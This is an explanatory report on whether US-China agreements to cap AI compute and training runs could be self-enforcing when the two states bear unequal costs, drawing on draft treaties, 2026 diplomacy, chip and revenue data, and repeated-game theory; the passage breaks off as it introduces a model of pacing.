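# Sustaining international agreements to restrain AI compute and training runs when states face unequal costs

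## What a restraint agreement would limit, and why it must enforce itself

An international agreement to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) would commit two or more states to develop AI more slowly, or on a smaller scale, than they otherwise would. The most detailed proposals would limit computing power: the specialised chips used to build AI models, the data centres that house the chips, and the amount of calculation that may go into a single model. These proposals start with a deal between the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems, and bring in other countries later.

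No international agreement to restrain AI compute or training runs exists as of December 2026. Advocates of one fear that competition is pushing developers towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of intellectual work, before anyone knows how to control it. The usual reply is that a state that holds back alone gives the lead to a rival that doesn't. Here, "restraint" means keeping AI compute or training runs below the level a state would choose without an agreement, and "racing" means unrestrained competition, in which each state develops AI as fast as it finds worthwhile.

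No authority can force a great power to honor an agreement restraining AI, so restraint lasts only while each side prefers it to racing. Treaty scholars call an agreement self-enforcing when each party would rather keep it than break it, given how the others would respond to a breach. Whether an AI agreement could be self-enforcing depends first on what states would have to give up.

### Compute and training runs

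Compute is the main input of a frontier AI company. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two rival countries, defines it as the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab uses. A lab divides the same chips among three uses: serving customers with existing models (inference), research that produces stronger models, and research on making models safe.

A training run is the process that produces a model. For weeks or months, thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well on a vast body of data. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in that run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Installed compute is all the chips that a country or company has in place at a given date. A cap on training compute restricts only how states use their chips, so a state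 can comply fully while adding more chips that would let it break the cap faster each year.

Although people fear the software, a restraint agreement would limit chips, mostly because inspectors can find them. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, purpose-built chips. Only a few companies design them (Nvidia in the United States, Huawei in China) and only a few factories make them, as Scott Alexander, who wrote part of one of the proposals below, points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Most of the chips sit in data centres that draw as much electricity as a power plant produces, and inspectors can trace many of the rest through sales records. The forecasters behind that proposal estimate that a joint search by the US and Chinese governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Algorithms are harder to track because researchers can carry them out of the building in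 their heads.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The stricter of the two proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so developers had already passed the upper threshold when the proposal was published.

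To make the thresholds checkable, the draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A hidden cluster of 16 running at half their rated speed could therefore evade the monitoring rule quite easily, reaching 10²² FLOP in roughly two weeks, but would need around four years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

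To verify compliance, intelligence services and police would first locate the chips using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power-consumption data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the inspectors' work.

The draft also restricts research, which is its most contested feature. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. The two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart, so after a little over four years at that rate, a run too small to need approval could match what only a banned run could achieve at the start. A compute cap alone would therefore limit capabilities less each year, so the draft bans research that advances general AI towards superintelligence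 or undermines verification. The checks on research are weaker, relying on interviews, informants and the fact that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, with room for other powers, and the halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would forgo useful AI and give up the American lead. They also leave existing chips in place so that people can keep using current models, but this shortens the time a state would need for a breakout, meaning a breach, usually secret, that aims to gain a lead before the other side responds. If states instead dismantled the chips and the factories, a state that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild.

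### Plan A

The second proposal would cut less and end sooner. *AI 2040*, a scenario with dates published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, explicitly presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Each declares its compute, and the world stops all new training runs while the two governments negotiate. Training then resumes under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. In 2035, when models have reached the level of the best human experts, development stops again for five years of work on making AI safe, then restarts in 2040.

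During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training may take place only in audited clusters. Plan A also requires frontier companies to open their algorithms to one another and to foreign governments, which the group calls total research transparency. This would expose the dangerous research that MIRI would suppress.

Plan A's oddest provision covers the deal's collapse. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, a post that quotes the scenario at length, describes how each power builds its new data centres where the rival could most easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal dissolves, each would destroy its own machines rather than let the other seize them. This arrangement, called mutually assured compute destruction, addresses a weakness in Plan A, which lets states go on building data centres that a state could use to race as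 soon as it quit the deal.

The two groups disagree about what the years of an agreement could achieve, as well as about the danger. The AI Futures Project expects any treaty to fail eventually and thinks a complete halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade, so it wants to use the years of cooperation to solve the safety problem. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that this would solve it. In comments that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future yet written, but expects researchers who work on the problem with AI help to settle on wrong answers. He hopes the attempt would frighten leaders into a full shutdown. Both groups accept that the agreement is limited by how long it lasts, and neither can rely on a body above the two governments to prolong it.

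### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments are a long way from agreeing to either text. Much of the pressure for a slowdown in the autumn of 2026 came from within the industry. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing frontier development, and the heads of OpenAI and other companies joined in commitments. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed these commitments, which faced the objection that a government that restrains its own companies may lose technological leadership to a foreign programme.

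President Donald Trump asked American companies not to slow down, according to Mint. Before receiving the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington that month, he said of AI policy, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China's position was the same. The White House nevertheless announced two results of the summit, a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a bilateral channel for communication about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese State Council confirming both in nearly identical words, with "AI" in place of "SI" (super intelligence), the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Both provide for discussion, but neither obliges either country to build or train less.

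A few days later, on September 29, the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord carries no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. This rule covers the use of AI in war, and Bessent distinguished it from the competition to build AI, in which he said the United States "must stay ahead". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the rule. Trump spoke afterwards of "moderate regulations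 for safety purposes" that the two countries would work on together, but in the same few days he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

The United States limits Chinese compute unilaterally, through export controls. It licenses the sale of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip to China and withholds better ones. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including those on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Export controls like these hold back a rival, whereas a restraint agreement would also hold back the state that signs it. As of early December 2026, no binding limit of that kind applies to either country's compute or training runs.

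### Why a court cannot do the work

Within a country, a party harmed by a broken contract can sue, and the state will seize the other party's assets if it ignores the judgment. Between states, the nearest equivalent is the International Court of Justice, which can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, either in general or for the treaty in dispute. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, during a case that Nicaragua had brought against it, and China has none in force.

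An AI treaty could give the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes, but the court has no police to enforce its rulings. The United Nations Charter leaves enforcement to the Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. When the court ruled for Nicaragua and against the United States in 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. A ruling can still embarrass a government or give its allies a reason to complain, but that is unlikely to outweigh what a state believes to be a decisive lead in AI.

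The MIRI draft assumes that members must enforce the agreement themselves. They would use diplomacy, sanctions and, if these fail, whatever means they have to disrupt a forbidden project. The council that would authorise these measures consists at first of the two states most able to cheat. Non-members add a further problem, but even with only two parties, each must gain more from complying than from cheating.

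### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows the difficulty compactly. Suppose two states each decide once, in secret, whether to restrain their AI programme or race. A payoff is a number for how much a state values an outcome. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* gives four payoffs, which are the same for both states. In each cell below, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

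| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If one state races while the other holds back, the racing state gets the breakout payoff of 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Each state gets 2.5 if both hold back and 1.0 if both race.

These numbers follow from a short list of assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each state. Strategic control of the technology is worth a further 4, which a successful breakout captures whole and which the two otherwise split evenly. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. A catastrophe, which wipes out everything except the costs, has a probability of 10% if neither state races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. The payoffs are then:

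- Breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Mutual restraint: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- Mutual racing: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Waiting while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan acknowledges that no evidence establishes the values of survival and control, so the figures illustrate a structure and are not measurements. Real states would also lose different amounts by accepting restraint, but for now only the order of the four payoffs matters.

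If B restrains, A gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by restraining. Racing is A's dominant choice, meaning that it is better whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both states race and each gets 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both states end up worse off even though neither has made a mistake.

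A treaty does not help if the game is played only once. Signing it changes none of the four payoffs, so a state that has promised to restrain still gains 0.7 by breaking the promise if its partner is honest and 0.4 if its partner is cheating too. Even perfect inspection would not change this unless somebody acted on the findings. The incentive to comply has to come from something that follows the choice, such as the prospect of dealing with the same rival again.

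### The trust dilemma

Some writers think this picture is too dark. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it were sure the other would too, and races only because it is not sure. People who favour a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions count against racing, and that winning would be worth little. If the technology is that powerful, a rival that sees itself losing has reason to attack the project before it is complete, perhaps by cyberattack or with conventional weapons. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and whoever did control it would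 hold enough power at home to end democratic government.

In terms of the table, Katzke and Futerman deny that breakout beats mutual restraint. Under Gan's formulas, with everything else unchanged, the breakout payoff drops below the 2.5 for mutual restraint once the chance of catastrophe from a single racing state exceeds 34%. Gan assumes 20%. At 40%, breakout yields 2.2 and waiting yields 0.4. A state that expects its rival to restrain then does best to restrain too, since 2.5 is more than 2.2, but a state that expects its rival to race still does best to race, since 1.0 is more than 0.4. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice for a state that is at least two-thirds sure its rival will restrain.

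In a trust dilemma, verification can be enough, because a state that sees its rival restraining has no wish to cheat. Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about verification, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. That looks doubtful when the same chips can serve customers one day and train a stronger model the next, which is why both proposals above put inspectors inside data centres.

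The larger difficulty is that leaders act on the payoffs they believe in. A president who thinks the winner of the race simply wins, and who has called the technology "almost completely good", is not weighing a 40% chance of catastrophe from an American breakout. Xi has spoken more of keeping AI under human control, though such statements don't bind him. In a single round, one state with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma is also enough to prevent restraint. That state races whatever its rival does, and the more cautious rival, foreseeing this, races too because racing then gives it 1.0 rather than 0.4.

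The prisoner's dilemma is a safer assumption than the trust dilemma for designing an agreement, even though the trust dilemma may well describe the true stakes better. Terms strong enough to keep a state compliant when it is tempted to break out will also work for a state that only needs reassurance, and negotiators could not be certain which kind they were dealing with.

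## How the costs of restraint differ between states

A state's cost of restraint is the money, security or position it gives up by making cuts. The United States and China would give up different things in a pause, although Gan assumes in the payoff table that the cost is the same for both. American companies own several times as much compute as Chinese companies, earn about ten times as much from AI and have the best models. Chinese companies are some months behind and hope to catch up. The state with the higher cost will usually be the one that limits how deep the cuts go.

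Restraint costs money in lost sales and idle chips. The leader, meaning the state ahead in AI capability, also gives up some of its lead or the chance to extend it, while the follower gives up the chance to overtake. Both have to let inspectors see things they would rather keep secret.

### Lost revenue and idle chips

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much as those two companies.

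Chinese companies have more at stake than their current sales. The Beijing developer Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). In July 2026, the stock market valued the company at $65 billion, more than 600 times that revenue. Its shareholders are paying for expected growth, and a long halt would prevent much of it.

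A limit on training would let companies keep selling their existing models, but it could still force the leader to lower its prices. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking of models, reports that in late November Anthropic charged four times as much per unit of text for Claude Fable 5.2 as the Chinese company Moonshot charged for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic could hardly keep that premium if Moonshot caught up while the limit held Anthropic back. The effect would vary by company, since Google already sells its top-ranked model at Moonshot's price.

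The cost of a limit that switched chips off would fall mainly on American shareholders. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, and owners would have to keep paying for idle data centres while newer chips made their hardware obsolete. A limit on frontier training alone would leave much less hardware idle, because most AI compute is probably used by companies other than the top labs.

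Comparisons of total investment are less reliable. *US vs China*, a website that compares the two countries, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. This ratio exaggerates the American share of the costs of restraint because it leaves out state money, which matters more in China. Chatham House, a British research institute, compares $98 billion of Chinese AI investment in the same year with $110 billion of private American investment, which makes the two countries look almost equal. But the Chinese figure is a total while the American one covers only private investment, and the American figure is less than half the one in the AI Index.

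### Compute and the supply of chips

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that about 72% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. World AI compute capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 and has reached the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI (2026).

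The Chinese share is the least certain of these numbers. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. At the top of that range, the American advantage would be closer to four to one than seven to one. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally permit and the smuggling estimate leaves out.

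New supply is more lopsided than the existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia about 23 million. That puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within the estimate's error range. American export controls account for much of the gap. They keep China from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so its chip makers can't pack transistors as densely as Taiwan's can. They also restrict high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

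China can fill part of its chip shortfall with foreign chips, but only by smuggling them or with Washington's consent. The H200s that Washington agreed to in December 2025 were the most powerful AI chips it had ever cleared for China, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. An agreement that let China buy more chips could therefore leave it with more compute than it would have had in a race. If the agreement kept export controls in place, China would be accepting a second limit in addition to the existing one.

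Forecasts differ on where China would stand without an agreement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of the world's AI compute, measured in gigawatts of power, will rise from about 11% to about 15% by 2031. This measure does not account for differences in chip efficiency. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

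China is much closer to the United States in models than in chips. Many of its best models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, so the lag between open-weight and closed models is a fair guide to the gap between the countries. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding the first day on which a public closed model had matched an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

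Other methods put the lag of Chinese models at anywhere from a few weeks to eight months. In April CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the same model was only about two months behind. The difference is probably due to the choice of tests. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and included some that no developer could have prepared for. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of the leading Chinese models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

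The smallest estimates of the gap came with the release of Kimi K3 that month. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had shrunk to a few weeks, according to Xataka's *China ha alcanzado a EEUU en IA de frontera*. However, a British and American evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found the model significantly weaker on hacking tasks than the newest frontier systems. Hacking is arguably the more telling test for a government considering military uses.

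Stanford's AI Index went further than Fedasiuk and declared the gap "effectively closed", as Business Today (2026) reports. The Index relies on Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In late November the top American model scored 1527 and the top Chinese model 1488. On Arena's scale, a 39-point difference means users would choose the American answer about 56% of the time. These votes reflect which answers people like in conversation, and they can miss large differences on work that few users ask for.

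The lag between public models seems to be roughly three to eight months. It could be longer between the strongest private models, since American companies may reach a given level well before they release anything. Months are also an awkward unit when progress is speeding up, because a three-month lead then represents more progress than it did a year earlier.

### What inspection gives away

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists, think inspection itself is the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model one state that may secretly build weapons and another that watches it. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ in each period. If it hasn't succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Let G be what the arming state gains from having the new weapons rather than being caught and punished, and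 let S be what the deal is worth to the two states together, over and above what they would get without it. The arming state can be kept honest if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where δ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next period counts against the present one. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the largest reward for compliance that the other state could offer, multiplied by the chance that cheating brings it to an end, either because the new weapons appear or because somebody discovers the programme first. If weapons are more valuable or quicker to build, τ has to be higher. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

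A second condition, the security requirement, puts an upper limit on τ, the level of access. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. The more they learn, the better the watching state would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some level of access it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the level of access needed to ensure compliance lies below that limit.

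In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspectors could learn about compliance and nothing else, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Distrust alone therefore cannot fully explain why states so rarely limit their arms. Their starkest case is Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that the programmes continued.

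How badly inspection conflicts with secrecy depends on what inspectors need to see and what else is in the building. Inspectors could do much of the counting of AI compute from outside, but to tell a training run from a commercial service they would need to look inside, where companies keep their methods and model weights. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept outside access to either.

By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, inspections would be riskier for China than for the United States. They expect the conflict between transparency and security to be worst in a closed state, where the government conceals much about its economy and armed forces, and mildest where private firms own the sites and a free press has already reported a good deal. If about a third of China's compute is smuggled, an honest declaration of its chips' serial numbers would also help American investigators find the smugglers.

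American companies have more that a rival would want to copy. In Coe and Vaynman's model, exposure hurts the inspected state only if the deal breaks down and conflict follows. But an algorithm leaked from an American lab would help Chinese developers immediately, even if both sides kept the agreement, because they could use it to build a better AI system with their permitted compute. Coe and Vaynman's model therefore probably understates the cost of inspection for a technological leader. Plan A would impose this cost by design, because it calls for total research transparency.

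### Who pays under four kinds of limit

The split of costs between the same two states can vary greatly with what an agreement limits. Suppose the leader has 70 units of installed compute and the follower has 10, roughly the estimated American and Chinese shares. If they raced, each would double its compute within a year. Each uses a tenth of its compute for its largest training run.

| Position after one year | Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Leader's largest run | Follower's largest run |
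|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 140 | 20 | 14 | 2 |
| Ceiling of 2 on any training run | 140 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Freeze at present levels | 70 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Cut of 50% from present levels | 35 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal national totals of 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

**A ceiling on training runs.** A ceiling of 2 cuts the leader's largest run to a seventh of what it would have been in a race and leaves the follower's unchanged. The leader loses the advantage of having the biggest model, but it keeps all its chips and can use them to serve customers or to train many models at the permitted size. If each state used all its chips for such runs, the leader could do 70 at once and the follower 10.

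The ceiling would constrain the follower too after another year of doubling, when it would want a training run of 4. A lower ceiling, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, constrains both states from the start.

A ceiling on training runs also disrupts ordinary business least because, unlike limits on installed compute, it leaves most civilian AI alone. Governments want to restrain military competition in a technology without losing its valuable civilian uses, which is difficult. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies this problem for technology in general.

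Under **a freeze at present levels**, each state gives up half of the compute it would have had, 70 units for the leader and 10 for the follower. Neither has to switch anything off, but the ratio stays at seven to one for as long as the freeze lasts, however good the follower's chip industry becomes. Better algorithms could still bring the follower's models closer to the leader's, unless the agreement also froze training.

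Whether a freeze is worse for the follower than racing depends on which state would have grown faster. Suppose the leader starts with 70 units of compute and the follower with 10, a ratio of seven to one. If the follower tripled its compute to 30 while the leader doubled to 140, racing would narrow the ratio to less than five to one, and a freeze would prevent that improvement. If the leader tripled to 210 while the follower doubled to 20, racing would widen the ratio to more than ten to one, so a freeze would keep the follower closer to the leader. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so in either case a freeze of even a year or two would mean forgoing more compute than the world has now.

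**An equal percentage cut** of one half would require the leader to shut down 35 units and the follower 5. The ratio would stay at seven to one, while the absolute gap would fall from 60 to 30. This rule can be harder on the follower, even though it looks even-handed and the leader pays far more in dollars, because some needs don't shrink in proportion. If a country needs 8 units to run the AI services that its companies and hospitals already depend on, the leader still has plenty after the cut, but the follower does not have enough.

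**Equal national totals.** If each state is limited to 10 units, the leader has to shut down 60 of its 70 while the follower gives up only future growth. If the limit is 40, the leader shuts down 30 and the follower can quadruple. Parity is the best outcome for the follower and the worst for the leader, which loses its lead and most of what it has paid for. For the United States, a limit of 10 would mean shutting down about six-sevenths of the AI compute in the country, and any president would be unlikely to agree to that without a very large concession in return.

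### The American and Chinese complaints

Officials and analysts on each side have reasons to think a deal would hurt their own country more. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States should not slow its developers down with excessive regulation. On this view, the American lead is so small that any pause would end it. Chatham House adds that Washington has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home.

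The second point is a poor objection to a treaty, because a treaty would slow Chinese companies too, whereas an American law slows only American ones. Sacks's argument is better, but its strength depends on the kind of limit. It is strong against a ceiling, since American companies would stop there while Chinese ones drew level. It is weak against a freeze on training in both countries, because if Chinese models are catching up during a race, then racing isn't preserving the American lead, and a freeze would keep what is left of it.

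The chip figures give the United States a better reason to hesitate than the model figures do. If Epoch AI is right about Huawei's memory shortage, the American advantage in compute will probably grow until at least 2028. Washington would give up an advantage it expects to have, and the revenue from it, by agreeing to a freeze now.

The Chinese complaint is that restraint comes with measures that keep China behind. In September Dario Amodei combined his call for pacing with proposals to block chip sales to China, prevent the theft of model weights and restrict distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst who spoke to The Indian Express, expects Beijing to judge such a plan by its effect on competition as well as its safety benefits. When Reuters asked about the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's warning against a Chinese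 lead, China's Foreign Ministry replied that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Zhao reads this as an objection to the framing, which leaves open what China would think of a particular limit.

China has perhaps a seventh of America's compute, and a freeze would preserve that gap for as long as it lasted. This supports China's complaint about a freeze, but less so if the freeze is short. Epoch AI forecasts that China would not catch up in chips by 2030 anyway, so it would lose little ground in a three-year compute freeze. If the agreement also stopped training, China's larger loss over that period would be progress in models.

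A long freeze could be worse for China than a short one. Huawei plans to release its first AI chip with stacked layers of logic in 2030, and stacking is its main hope of making up for less advanced factories. China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after that. The halt proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute could last for decades. It would begin while China was weak in chips and could continue through the years when China might otherwise have become strong. Chinese negotiators who expect that improvement would have good reason to accept a short freeze and refuse a long one.

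## How the threat to resume racing can hold an agreement together

A state will keep even a burdensome agreement if breaking it would leave the state worse off. With no court to impose a penalty, most of the deterrent has to come from the other side's response, and the most readily available response is to stop complying too. If one state caught the other training a forbidden model, it could resume racing, and both would be back where they would have been without a deal. That would be worse for both if both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The threat to resume racing after a breach is called a reversion threat.

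### How patient a state has to be

Suppose the two states in Gan's payoff table choose between restraint and racing every year instead of once, and each sees at the end of the year what the other did. The yearly payoffs are C = 2.5 for mutual restraint, R = 1.0 for mutual racing and T = 3.2 for breakout. Gan assigns these numbers to final outcomes, so using them as yearly payoffs assumes that no single year settles the contest.

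Both states adopt the strictest reversion threat, which game theorists call a grim trigger: restrain for as long as both have restrained, and race for ever after a single breach. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the agreement is worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

Breaking it brings T for one year and R in every later year, which is worth

T + δR + δ²R + … = T + δR/(1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good as a breach if C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, which rearranges to

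δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With Gan's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. Breaching the agreement gains a state 0.7 once and loses it 1.5 in every later year, so a state does better by complying if it gives next year at least a third as much weight as this year.

The discount factor, δ, combines a decision-maker's patience with the chance that next year will still matter to them. A government that discounts the future by 5% a year, and sees a 20% yearly chance that the agreement will end for unrelated reasons, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is easily high enough for it to comply. A leader who cares only about their own time in office, and has a 75% chance of losing it within the year, has a δ of at most 0.25 and would cheat.

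The year is also an arbitrary unit. Whether the threat works depends on how long a breach goes unanswered. For a state with a yearly δ of 0.76, it works as long as the response comes within about four years.

These results depend heavily on how much governments value strategic control of the technology and how dangerous they think racing is. The threat to resume racing is weakest when they value control highly and see little danger. If control is worth 10 to each state instead of 4, Gan's formulas give T = 8.0, C = 5.2 and R = 2.8, and δ has to be at least 0.54. As the value of control rises further, the threshold approaches 0.70. The threshold is also 0.70 if control stays at 4 but governments see no danger of catastrophe, because restraint then saves them only the cost of development.

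A grim trigger is also harsher than it needs to be, since a milder punishment is enough to deter a more patient state. If the states raced for one year after a breach and then went back to restraint, the cheat would lose 1.5 once, and compliance would require 1.5δ ≥ 0.7, or a δ of at least 0.47.

The threat to resume racing is credible only if carrying it out is worthwhile. With Gan's payoffs it is worthwhile, because racing is the better reply to a rival that races. But both sides would then have a reason to renegotiate, as Farrell and Maskin (1989) pointed out in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*.

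### Friedman and the folk theorem

The economist James Friedman proved the general result in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). In a one-shot game, an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone, as when both states race. Friedman showed that if players repeat the game without end and are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the one-shot equilibrium does. They keep to that outcome until somebody deviates, then revert permanently to the one-shot equilibrium. In the case of AI, the threat to resume racing could sustain any agreement that leaves both states better off than racing, provided both care enough about the future.

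The folk theorem covers more outcomes, because it requires only that each player get more than the worst payoff the others could force on it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version for two players who discount the future, in which the punishers also prefer to carry out the punishment. In many games players can punish a cheat more harshly than by returning to the one-shot equilibrium, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where the worst that B can do to A is to race, and A can still get 1.0 by racing back. The threat to resume racing is therefore the harshest penalty available, unless states add something from outside the game, such as sanctions or sabotage.

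The theorem allows a wide range of agreements, from equal terms to very unequal ones, and does not predict which one states will choose. Suppose A restrains every year while B restrains for three years and races in the fourth. B averages 2.675 a year and A averages 2.025. A would surely resent the arrangement, but both averages are well above the 1.0 that each state gets if both race, so sufficiently patient states could sustain it.

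Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, however patient the states are, because neither gains by holding back alone if it expects the other to race every year. Gan finds that mutual racing remains possible even where an agreement could hold, in a model in which the states pay for monitoring. A treaty can therefore be useful even if it changes no payoffs, because it gives both governments a reason to expect restraint and a shared definition of a breach.

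A known end date causes a separate problem. In the final year of a fixed-term pause, the states have no future restraint to lose, so both race. Knowing this, they have nothing to protect in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Fudenberg and Maskin note that experience and experiments suggest more cooperation than this reasoning implies, and they show that a small doubt about whether the other side is fully rational can be enough to restore cooperation.

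Plan A's second halt, for example, has a fixed end in 2040. The two governments would still have something to lose by cheating, because they would have to deal with each other after that. But they would be safer if the end depended on progress in safety research, because there would be no known final year and so no obvious point at which to start cheating.

### Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing

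AI progress accumulates, so a state that raced for a year would keep what it had built. A game that repeats the same payoff table each year leaves this out, because a state that cheats one year starts the next no stronger than before. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models accumulation, along with a danger that both players share.

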